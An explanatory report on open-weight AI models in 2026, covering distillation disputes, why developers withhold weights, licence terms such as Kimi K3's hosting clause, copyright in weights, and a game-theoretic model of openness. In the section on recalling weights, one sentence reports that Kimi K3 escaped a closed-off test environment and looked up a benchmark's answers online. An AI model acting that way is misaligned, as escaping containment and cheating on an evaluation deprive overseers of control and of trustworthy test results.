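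Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A lawyer who asks a hosted model to find the weak point in a contract may get two sentences back, while the trace runs to several pages and includes the clauses the model checked and the mistakes it corrected.

A rival can distil a hosted model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the replies. If the replies include reasoning traces, the new model can learn how to reach the answers as well as the answers themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives this as a reason for keeping "protected reasoning" from users. A developer can hide traces only when it hosts the model, because anyone who runs downloaded weights can read everything the model writes.

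Developers routinely distil their own models, as Meta did to make Muse Glimmer, but the disputes of 2026 were about training on a competitor's outputs without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running what it called the largest such campaign it knew of.

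The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against those four companies, as well as StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of their strategy. At the end of the month OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI first saw this activity in early July, about two weeks before Kimi K3 came out, so it can't explain much of K3's success.

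The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence. These details suggest that the agencies were careless about dates and grouped permitted uses with forbidden ones, though they don't refute the main accusation.

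Chinese commentators mostly defend distillation. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that the whole industry uses the technique and called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A September 2026 commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu is more critical of the Chinese companies, whose founders it calls politically naive, but it also argues that Anthropic uses one name for three separate matters: breaking a contract, opening fake accounts, and secretly forwarding users' requests abroad. The commentary says the aim is a law against training on a model's outputs, although the actual complaint is commercial. It adds that companies call it fair to train on other people's work but object when others train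 on theirs.

The charge of inconsistency has some force, because a company that trained on newspapers without asking isn't well placed to argue that learning from published text is theft. But Anthropic's customers accept terms of service, which most of the newspapers' readers did not, and fraud is illegal whatever the law decides about distillation. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes borrowing in both directions, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But those developers are using weights that the Chinese companies chose to publish.

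Distillation seems to save time, which is why developers try hard to prevent it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Preventing distillation can also harm honest users. The American agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their models' replies to suspected distillers, so a wrongly suspected customer could receive worse answers without knowing it.

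### The strongest model

A developer's strongest model earns the most while it is ahead of its competitors. Suppose one brings in $100 million a month after running costs and keeps its lead for six months. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, hosting providers can sell the same model at close to cost, and most of that $600 million is at risk. After six months, the best-paying customers have moved to the model's successor, so publishing the weights costs the developer far less. Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 and sells access through its API. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model as part of Meta's most capable series. Three days after the launch, Meta published the weights of a weaker model.

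Developers also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If they find a dangerous flaw, they can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that Kimi K3 escaped from a closed-off test environment in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot had planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, so people had probably already downloaded copies.

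Delaying a release by a few months protects a company's sales and gives testers time to find safety problems, so the delay alone is weak evidence of the company's motive.

### Older, smaller and reduced models

Many companies deal with this by publishing a weaker model and selling a stronger one.

| Developer | Weights it published | What it kept closed | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Muse Spark, at that time | Glimmer is much smaller |
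| Meta | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Spark Open is weaker and probably based on an older version |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | GPT-5 | The open models are less capable |
| xAI | Grok-1 and Grok-2.5 | Grok 4.6 | The open models are several versions old |

Muse Spark Open came out after Muse Spark 1.3 but performed worse, and some observers suspected that its extra safety training was the cause. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought it much more likely that Meta had started from the older version 1.2, which it had already promised to open. If so, the safety training lowered the model's score by only one point on a widely used performance index, and most of the gap between Meta's open and closed models comes from Meta's choice of which model to release.

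According to Lü (2026), in *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道*, xAI opens its previous generation of models to attract developers and gather feedback while keeping the advantage of its core technology. She thinks xAI might open Grok 4.6 after several more versions. Users can therefore keep their own copy of an older model but have to pay for access to the current best one.

The pattern has exceptions. DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro in August 2026. On the same day, Alibaba opened a flagship model from its top "Max" class for the first time, although it kept the later Qwen4-Max closed.

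### Removing an ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the text and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026, but kept general programming material. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

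Moonshot then compared the released model with others on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled setting.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. This is probably because finding flaws in software is close to ordinary programming, so a model that gets much better at one gets better at the other. The cuts also probably affected only the later training, since K3.1 Pro shares its base with K3. A user with the weights can try to teach the model what Moonshot left out.

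Moonshot met its own standard, since DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than the released version and would have scored lower than the uncut one. But if every developer promises only to stay behind the best open model, the least cautious developer sets the limit for all of them.

Moonshot's motives are unclear. It weakened an ability that some customers would pay for and has announced no paid version that keeps it, which suggests real concern about misuse. It also had political reasons. The week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. The White House had also accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and releasing a model with record hacking scores would probably have made its position worse.

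### Android's open base

Google followed a similar policy with Android, its operating system for phones, long before current AI models existed. Android's base is open-source software that any manufacturer can use and change. Google's own apps, including its app store, are proprietary, and manufacturers need a contract to install them. Few people outside China wanted a phone without the app store, so Google could use its apps to influence what manufacturers did with the open-source base.

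The European Commission decided in 2018 that Google had abused its dominant position through three kinds of contract, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026). Manufacturers could license the app store only if they also installed Google's search app and its Chrome browser. To license the store and the search app, they also had to promise not to sell devices with versions of Android that Google hadn't approved. And some manufacturers and mobile networks received a share of Google's advertising revenue if they installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

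The second condition limited Android's openness the most. A manufacturer could write its own version, but if it sold even one phone with that version, it could lose the app store on all its other phones. Google defended the condition as a way to keep versions of Android compatible. Compatibility matters to people who write and use apps, but the courts did not accept it as a justification.

The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026, and Google cannot appeal further within the EU, according to The Next Web's *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine* (2026).

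The ruling concerns conditions that a dominant company attached to the closed part of its product, and doesn't prevent companies from opening one part of a product while keeping another closed. AI developers currently have less of this market power, because downloaded weights work without their maker's other products and users can choose among many models. That could change if people came to depend on a developer's closed agents or app store as they do on Google's.

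### Safety and sales

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies warned American policymakers about powerful open-weight models in 2026. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that nobody can recall or update weights once they are released. Anthropic also argues that a company that copies a model's abilities through distillation is unlikely to copy its safeguards, so the copy could help with biological weapons even if the original refuses.

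OpenAI's position is milder. It has warned against distillation, but a spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models is "not an argument against openness". The company wants a national framework under which the government would evaluate new models quickly and get the best tools to people who defend computer systems. It hasn't explained how open releases would fit into this framework.

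Both companies, however, sell closed models and would gain from limits on free ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, meaning that established companies could use safety rules to keep competitors out. Supporters of open weights also see it as a benefit that no single company can decide who uses a model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

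A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check its evidence, but it doesn't make the rule wrong. Amodei is right about recall, but how much that matters depends on what else people can already download. In September 2026 Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). If Anthropic is right, attackers already have a very capable tool, and keeping a weaker model closed does little to stop them. The argument for withholding is much stronger when a model can do something dangerous that no open model can.

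The risk of misuse is also a stronger reason to withhold some artifacts than others. A flagship model's weights could help someone attack a hospital's computers, but it is hard to see how a figure for the energy used in training could.

### Telling the two motives apart

Companies can have both motives, and usually do. Their decisions still give some indication of which matters more.

| What to check | What a safety motive predicts | What a commercial motive predicts | Evidence so far |
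|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts that nobody could misuse | The developer publishes them | It keeps them back as well | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of 34 points for disclosing what went into their models |
| Published risk thresholds | Models that pass become open, and those that fail stay closed | Models that pass can stay closed | Muse Spark Open met Meta's thresholds for release |
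| Paid access to a dangerous ability | The developer limits or monitors it | Any customer can buy it | Moonshot cut hacking material from the model it also sells |
| Old models weaker than open rivals | The developer publishes them or explains the remaining risk | They stay closed while they earn money or reveal useful methods | xAI has opened two old models |

A poor result on one of these is only weak evidence. A developer may keep an old model closed because attackers could study its weights to find tricks that also work on its successor. A company that hides its energy use may have a cautious legal department and may be sincere about the danger of releasing its weights, but it can't use that danger to explain all its secrecy.

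Published thresholds are the most useful of the four because they commit a company to a standard that others can check. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. OpenAI applied its framework to gpt-oss by fine-tuning a copy of the larger model for biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and reported that the copy stayed below the framework's "High" level of risk. It treated the main reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" for biology, which is consistent with its decision to release the weights of gpt-oss but not those of GPT-5. But OpenAI also withheld the weights of the older GPT-4o, which it had rated below "High", so the threshold was not its only reason for keeping models closed.

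Meta has explained its decisions in less detail. It reported that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds its framework sets for release. Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology, according to Kitson. Those reasons have very different implications, and Meta could help clarify which applies to Muse Wonder by testing it against the same thresholds and publishing the result. If Muse Wonder passed, security would no longer explain why it is closed.

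## How do licence terms keep control over a model that anyone can download?

A developer can't stop people from running weights they have downloaded, but it can use a licence to limit what they may legally do with them. The licence is a text released with the weights that permits their use on certain conditions. Anyone who copies a copyrighted work without the owner's permission, or breaks the conditions of that permission, risks a lawsuit. Breaking the conditions of a model licence carries this risk only if copyright covers weights, which is far from certain.

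Some developers reuse a standard software licence. The MIT licence lets people use, change, share and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Apache 2.0 is almost as permissive. It also lets people use the contributors' patents, but anyone who passes on altered files has to mark the changes. Both licences give a student and Google the same rights. Other developers write their own terms, and the extra conditions suggest which competitors or uses worry them.

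### Thresholds for large companies

Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, a company needs separate permission if its products and those of its affiliates (companies under the same ownership) have more than 700 million monthly users. Meta can refuse for any reason. Only a few companies are that large, including Google, Apple and ByteDance, which compete with Meta for people's attention or control the phones its apps run on. Meta wasn't selling access to its models when it wrote this clause, so it had little reason to object to smaller companies making money from them.

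Meta applied its limit of 700 million monthly users to the calendar month before it released each version. A start-up that reached the limit a year after Llama 3.2's release could keep using that version, but would need permission for the next one. Alibaba's older licence for Qwen, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, set a lower limit of 100 million monthly users for the product using the model.

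Thresholds like these don't affect a hosting provider with a few hundred business customers, however much it earns. That suited Meta, but it is a problem for Moonshot, which makes most of its money by selling access to its own models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT text, adding only a requirement that very large products display the model's name (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Modified MIT License*). A year later, the licence for Kimi K3 also required large hosting providers to negotiate with Moonshot. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) credited Moonshot with dropping the "modified MIT" label and describing K3 as open-weight instead of open source.

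### Duties on hosting providers

Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, includes the whole licence. The second of its five short sections covers "Model as a Service", which means letting customers use or fine-tune a language model with real control over the inputs, settings or training data. This includes selling API access, but not building a chatbot into a shopping site or passing requests on to a model that somebody else hosts.

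A company that sells access to other developers' models must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The rule depends much more on the kind of company than on how it uses K3. Amazon sells such access, so it would need an agreement even to run K3 behind a feature of its online shop. The technology blog Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

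The clause also gives Moonshot some protection against being undercut on price. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them charging Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The licence may explain why they didn't charge less, although a shortage of computing capacity for such a large model could also be the reason.

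Meta adopted a similar rule for Muse Spark Open in October 2026, when it was also selling access to its models. Riley reported that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Developers who adapt the model or ship it inside their own software pay no fee. The rule covers hosting providers far smaller than the companies with 700 million users that Meta had once worried about. Meta still wants some providers to carry the model, and launched it with Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq and several others.

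Alibaba set its threshold for Qwen3.8-Max at $50 million over 12 months, according to an August 2026 eWeek article. On the day Alibaba published the weights, Lü passed on market reports of a $20 million threshold and a revenue share whose size was still under discussion. Alibaba hadn't commented at that point, and later accounts give the threshold as $50 million.

Alibaba's rule also covers makers of "AI work assistants". The Community License for another Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, defines these as standalone products designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work. It lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples and excludes translation tools and shopping assistants. The restriction is very likely meant to protect Qoder and QwenWork. The Flash-Next licence has no revenue threshold, so even a two-person company selling a coding assistant built on that model would need permission.

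eWeek describes Alibaba's licences as a sales funnel. Developers start with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which is free under Apache 2.0, and grow until they need Max, when they have to negotiate or buy access from Alibaba's cloud. This is plausible for coding companies, but eWeek goes too far in concluding that every truly successful business eventually pays. A supermarket chain could run Max behind its customer service without crossing any of the reported lines. Alibaba also gives people a reason to use its cloud that has nothing to do with the licence. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that the downloadable version handles only text and lacks the hosted model's million-token context window, which is the amount of material a model can take in at once.

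### Three firms under the K3 licence

Suppose a small hosting provider belongs to a group that takes in $15 million a year. It can sell access to K3 at any price without asking Moonshot, as long as it obeys the law and keeps the copyright notice with any copies it passes on. But its affiliates' revenue counts too, so if a telephone company with billions in revenue bought the provider, the group would immediately be over the threshold. Because the licence contains no grace period, the provider would have to stop selling K3 until it had an agreement with Moonshot.

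A second provider takes in $25 million, but only $1 million of it comes from K3. It still needs an agreement, because the clause applies to its total revenue. If Moonshot asked for 30 percent of the K3 income, the provider would owe $300,000 a year. It would be better off dropping K3 if its profit on the model before that payment were less than $300,000. It could also avoid the clause by sending customers' requests to Moonshot or one of its certified partners, because the licence exempts that arrangement.

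The third firm is a bank with $50 billion in revenue, whose staff use K3 to summarise contracts. It owes Moonshot nothing, because the licence exempts internal use from both the hosting and the naming rules. The hosting rule wouldn't apply in any case, since the bank doesn't sell access to models.

That exemption ends when the model's outputs reach third parties. If the bank's app started using K3 to answer customers, the bank still wouldn't need an agreement, but the app would have to display "Kimi K3" prominently if its monthly revenue exceeded $20 million. If one of the bank's subsidiaries sold other companies access to language models, the whole group would need Moonshot's agreement for any commercial use of K3 outside the internal exemption.

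### Moonshot's talks with American cloud companies

The K3 licence doesn't include a price. In August 2026, Outlook Business, citing Reuters, reported that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and was asking for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3 services. Moonshot had reportedly offered other large customers similar terms and signed revenue-sharing deals with smaller cloud platforms. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, announced a revenue-sharing deal in July without disclosing the details. Lü also gives 30 percent as the maximum and says the actual share is negotiated case by case.

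A deal would have been the first major one of its kind between a Chinese AI company and a large American cloud provider. The companies had not settled how to split the revenue, who could access data, or how to audit the number of tokens customers used. American officials were also threatening to put Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

A 30 percent revenue share would affect prices as well as Moonshot's income. Suppose K3 costs a provider $7 per million tokens to run. Without the share, competition could push the price down to just over $7. A provider that pays the share keeps $7 of every $10 it charges, so it loses money at any price below $10. Moonshot doesn't pay the share on its own service, so if its costs were the same, it could charge $9 and still make a profit.

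K3's size makes the hosting clause more powerful. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and analysts expected few users to run K3 on their own hardware. Most people who want K3 will therefore use a hosting provider, and most large providers need Moonshot's agreement. The clause would have much less effect on a model that fits on a laptop, because dissatisfied customers could run the model themselves.

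### Names on products and models

Naming rules give the developer free publicity and make it harder for another company to pass the model off as its own. Moonshot's rule applies only to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and Alibaba uses the same thresholds for Qwen3.8-Max. Riley mentions no threshold for showing "Built with Muse Spark Open", so products of any size apparently have to display it.

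Some naming rules extend to other models. MiniMax's terms require anyone who uses its model to train or improve another, and then distributes the result, to put "MiniMax" at the start of the new model's name. Meta introduced a similar rule with Llama 3 in April 2024. An American company that sells to government agencies might pay a good deal to keep a Chinese model's name off its screens, so a naming rule can push a company to negotiate even when it owes no fee.

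### Limits on outputs, uses and places

Before Llama 3.1, Meta prohibited people from using Llama's outputs to improve any other large language model, to stop rivals from distilling it. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta dropped the ban and extended its naming rule to models trained on Llama's outputs, perhaps because so many developers were training on them that Meta gained more from being credited than from the ban. The K3 licence does not restrict training on outputs, so Moonshot allows competitors to train on K3's outputs, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing with Claude's.

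Acceptable-use rules are meant to prevent harmful or embarrassing uses. Llama's licence incorporates a separate policy that bans, among other things, military work and the operation of critical infrastructure, and Riley reports the same two bans for Muse Spark Open. But in November 2024 Meta allowed American national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, in effect choosing which armed forces could use the model. Moonshot's K3 licence only requires users to obey the law.

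A few developers exclude whole territories. Meta gave no rights in Llama 3.2's image-reading models to people living in the European Union or companies with their main place of business there, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from its licence for Hunyuan models. These clauses are mainly a response to regulators, because they let a developer argue that it never offered the model in a place whose rules it found risky. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) found no geographic restriction in the Qwen3.8-Max licence, despite speculation that it would have one.

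Termination clauses let a developer withdraw permission to use a model. A company that breaks Llama's terms can lose its licence and must then delete the model. It also loses the licence if it sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes its intellectual property, so a newspaper that had built a tool on Llama would have to give up the tool before suing over its articles. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable except for its patent rights, which end for anyone who brings a patent claim over the same material. The K3 licence has no termination clause.

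Google has gone from broad restrictions on Gemma, its family of small open-weight models, to almost none. The earlier terms required people to pass a list of prohibited uses on to their own users, and treated some models trained on Gemma's outputs as derivative models under the same rules. Google also reserved a right to restrict use remotely, though it is hard to see how it could do so with a file on someone else's computer. In 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

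| Licence | Who needs separate permission | Duty to show a name | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Nobody | None, beyond keeping the copyright notice | None |
| Apache 2.0, now used for Gemma 4 | Nobody | None, beyond keeping notices and marking changes | Patent rights end for those who bring patent claims |
| Gemma terms before version 4 | Nobody | None, beyond a notice in copies | Prohibited uses, which also cover derivative models |
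| Llama 3.2 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | "Built with Llama"; "Llama" in the names of models trained with it | Acceptable-use policy; no EU rights in image-reading models |
| Kimi K2 | Nobody | "Kimi K2" above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | None |
| Kimi K3 | Hosting providers with group revenue over $20 million in 12 months | "Kimi K3", at the same thresholds | Users must obey the law |
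| Muse Model License | Hosting providers with gross revenue over $20 million in 12 months | "Built with Muse Spark Open" | No military or critical-infrastructure use |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosting providers and makers of work assistants with revenue over $50 million in 12 months | The model's name, at the same thresholds as Kimi | None reported |

### Does copyright cover weights?

If nobody owns the copyright in K3's weights, people don't need Moonshot's permission to copy them, and the conditions attached to that permission lose most of their force. No court appears to have decided the question, and the Open Source Initiative left it open too.

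American copyright protects original expression by a human author. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that hard work alone doesn't earn copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. Both decisions make it harder for AI developers to claim copyright in a model's weights. Training is expensive, but nobody at Moonshot chose any of the 2.8 trillion numbers that make up K3's weights. Its engineers chose the data, the design and the training method, and copyright doesn't protect methods.

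Developers could reply that copyright already covers some machine output. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into instructions for a computer, and the programmer's copyright extends to those instructions. But compiled code carries out what the programmer wrote, while a model's weights come mostly from patterns in other people's text. Developers have a somewhat better argument about post-training, where people write many of the examples and select others, though it's doubtful how much of their expression remains in the weights. The case against copyright in weights looks stronger in the United States, but a developer with favourable facts might still win.

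The European Union has a separate right that protects substantial investment in a database. This seems a better fit for model weights, which are expensive to make, but it only protects makers from the EU, so it would help France's Mistral and not China's Moonshot. Weights may not count as a database anyway, because nobody can look up individual items in them.

Copyright clearly covers the software that comes with a model. Moonshot AI's licence applies to the weights, code and documentation as one package, so a provider that used Moonshot's code outside the licence's conditions would be taking an obvious legal risk. But Moonshot also gives instructions for running K3 with vLLM and SGLang, two independent programs, and a provider could use one of those instead.

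Developers can get some benefit from copyright without proving that they own it. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to websites that helped people download them. Websites have a strong incentive to comply, because ignoring a notice can make them liable. A small hosting provider may similarly agree to share revenue with a developer, because a lawsuit could cost more.

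### Does a contract bind the person who downloads?

Contract law could make the licence terms enforceable, since two parties can agree on conditions for using something that neither of them owns. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Meta asked people to fill in a form and accept the terms before they downloaded Llama, which is good evidence of agreement. A programmer can download and start K3 with a single command without ever seeing the licence.

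American courts have enforced terms that appeared on the user's screen, as in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), but in *Specht v. Netscape* (2002) a court refused to enforce terms that people could have found only by scrolling down past the download button. Microsoft couldn't plausibly claim that it didn't know the K3 licence terms after negotiating over them. But knowing about a condition isn't the same as promising to meet it, and no clause in the K3 licence makes using the model count as agreement. Moonshot wrote the licence as a permission, in the style of the MIT licence, and a permission works best when the licensor holds a copyright in what it licenses.

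Licence terms become harder to enforce as copies spread. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a compressed version of Meta's model, is labelled with the Muse licence, so people who download it at least have notice of the terms. Nvidia's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Max, says that Nvidia's own model agreement governs its use, describes the model as ready for commercial use and refers readers to Alibaba's page for more information. A provider could take that copy in good faith without learning about the $50 million threshold. Alibaba can still enforce its conditions if it has a copyright, because Nvidia can't give away rights it doesn't have. But if Alibaba has only a contract, it may have no claim against someone who dealt only with Nvidia.

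### Can a developer detect a breach?

Hosting is the easiest use to notice because providers advertise. Anyone can look up which companies sell K3 on OpenRouter and what they charge, and the revenue of many of these companies is public or easy to estimate. Their K3 sales are harder to check because the providers keep the usage records. A developer owed 30 percent must trust the provider's count unless it has a right to inspect those records. The K3 licence gives Moonshot no such right, which helps explain why auditing came up in its talks with the cloud companies.

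It can be hard to tell which model a finished product runs on. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user found Kimi's name in a technical identifier, and Cursor acknowledged the connection. Moonshot then said that Cursor had access through an authorised partner, so no licence breach was established. A company that renamed the identifier might have hidden the model's origin for much longer, particularly after heavy fine-tuning.

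Bans on particular uses are the hardest to police. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence, citing papers the researchers themselves had published. Meta said the use was unauthorised and against its policy, but it could not switch off the copy and had little prospect of enforcing a licence governed by California law against a foreign army. A company with a reputation and assets to lose is much more likely to comply.

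Large cloud companies also have a reason to follow the licence that doesn't depend on copyright. They want the next Kimi model on the day it comes out and Moonshot's help in running it efficiently, and Moonshot can refuse both to a provider that ignored its last licence. Such a refusal would matter much less to a company content to run K3 on its own machines for years.

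## What do economic models say about how open a developer should be?

Economists often treat the choice of openness as a game. They write equations for what each company can do and what it would earn from every combination of choices. Assuming each company chooses what is most profitable for it, they then work out how open the developer will make its AI model and what would change its decision. This shows what the developer should do only in the sense of what is most profitable, though economists can also use the equations to work out whether customers and the public gain.

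Two recent game-theoretic models focus on different factors. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a developer's decision about how open to be depends mainly on how good its AI model is before anyone else works on it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; latest version November 2026) assumes that competing AI models are equally good and examines how much a customer's experience with one discourages switching to another.

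### One developer and one adapter

Qiu and colleagues' game has two players. The developer has already trained a general model. The adapter is a company that fine-tunes it for a particular purpose, such as legal drafting, and sells the result. Their payoffs depend on these quantities:

- α₀ is the model's performance when the developer finishes it, and α₁ is its performance after fine-tuning. Revenue equals α₁.
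- ω is openness. It runs from 0, where the developer releases nothing, to 1, where the model is fully open. A value just above 0 stands for a tightly closed hosted service.
- δ is the share of revenue that the developer would get from a closed model.
- ε is the reputation the developer gains from a fully open model, as a fraction of revenue.
- c is the cost of running the model, per unit of performance.
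- p is the cost of legal duties that apply only if openness falls below a threshold set by a regulator.

The players first agree on δ. The developer then chooses ω, and the adapter decides how much to improve the model. The developer's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁ − p

As the model becomes more open, the developer trades direct revenue for reputation. The developer also pays α₀ω to document the model and manage the risks of releasing it, but spends less on running it because users run it themselves. The last term is zero if the model is open enough to meet the regulator's threshold.

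The adapter's payoff is

(1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cωα₁

The firm that fine-tunes the model keeps whatever revenue the developer doesn't take, and pays for the fine-tuning and its share of the running costs. The fine-tuning cost rises with the square of the improvement, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much. This cost is also divided by ω, the model's openness, which makes a nearly closed model extremely expensive to improve.

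It takes only school algebra to find the adapter's best choice. For each unit of performance it adds, it keeps B = 1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω. An improvement of x therefore earns it an extra Bx − x²/ω. This is a parabola that opens downwards and crosses zero at x = 0 and x = Bω, so it peaks halfway between them. The adapter's best response is

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

The size of the improvement from fine-tuning doesn't depend on α₀. Fine-tuning can therefore increase a weak model's value several times over, while the same gain makes much less difference to a strong model.

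### A strong model and a weak one

As an illustration, suppose δ = 0.5, c = 0.1, ε = 0.3 and p = 0. Fixing δ simplifies the game, since the two companies bargain over it in Qiu and colleagues' model.

In one example, a developer releases a strong model (α₀ = 1) that is slightly open (ω = 0.2). The adapter keeps 0.58 for each unit of performance, so it improves the model by 0.2 × 0.58/2 = 0.058. The developer receives 0.46 × 1.058, or about 0.487. It pays 0.2 to open the model and about 0.085 to run it, which leaves 0.20.

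| Openness ω | Strong model after fine-tuning | Developer earns | Adapter earns | Weak model after fine-tuning | Developer earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.003 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.103 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| 0.2 | 1.058 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.158 | 0.040 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 1.45 | −0.57 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.065 | 0.293 |

The adapter prefers a fully open model in both cases. The developer wants to open only the weak model (α₀ = 0.1), because a 30 percent reputational gain on a much-improved model is worth more than half the revenue from a poor one. At these values, full openness stops being the developer's best choice once α₀ exceeds about 0.12.

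This threshold is so low largely because of the term α₀ω, which makes a strong model more expensive to open than a weak one. That is reasonable if the developer has to test a powerful model more carefully before release, but much of the other work, such as documentation, costs about the same however good the model is. Without the term, the developer would open any model up to α₀ = 1.35, and would earn 0.435 from opening the strong model in the table, against 0.40 from keeping it closed. Very strong models would still stay closed, but the point at which a developer should close depends heavily on a cost that Qiu and colleagues assumed but did not measure.

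The game can also cover commercial motives for openness if ε includes gains elsewhere in the business, such as a chip maker's extra sales. With α₀ω restored, ε would have to exceed about 0.97 for the developer to open the strong model. Few companies could expect an indirect gain nearly as large as the model's whole revenue, but a company that sells the hardware might.

### Why stop halfway?

With revenue split equally, the developer in this example always earns the most at one extreme of openness or the other. Partial openness can earn more when the developer has a strong claim on revenue. If δ = 1, the developer of a closed model takes all the revenue, so the adapter has no reason to improve the model. Opening it partway gives the adapter a share of ω. For a very weak model (α₀ = 0.05), the developer earns 0.045 when nearly closed, 0.100 when fully open and 0.104 at an openness of 0.89.

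In this model, a partly open developer gives up just enough revenue to make the adapter's effort worthwhile and keeps the rest. Qiu and colleagues found no formula for the δ that the two companies would agree on, so they searched for it numerically, mostly using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two payoffs. They also tried splits that maximise the sum of the payoffs or the smaller of the two. In general, better starting performance made the developer less open.

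### Rewarding openness through regulation

The European Union exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, which amounts to a penalty p on models that don't qualify. Qiu and colleagues show that a developer stays closed if

p < t(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

where t is the regulator's threshold. For the strong model above, with t = 0.2, the formula puts the necessary penalty at about 0.22. Comparing the payoffs directly gives 0.20. The formula is slightly too high because it uses the same final performance for the open and the closed model, even though the adapter improves an open one more.

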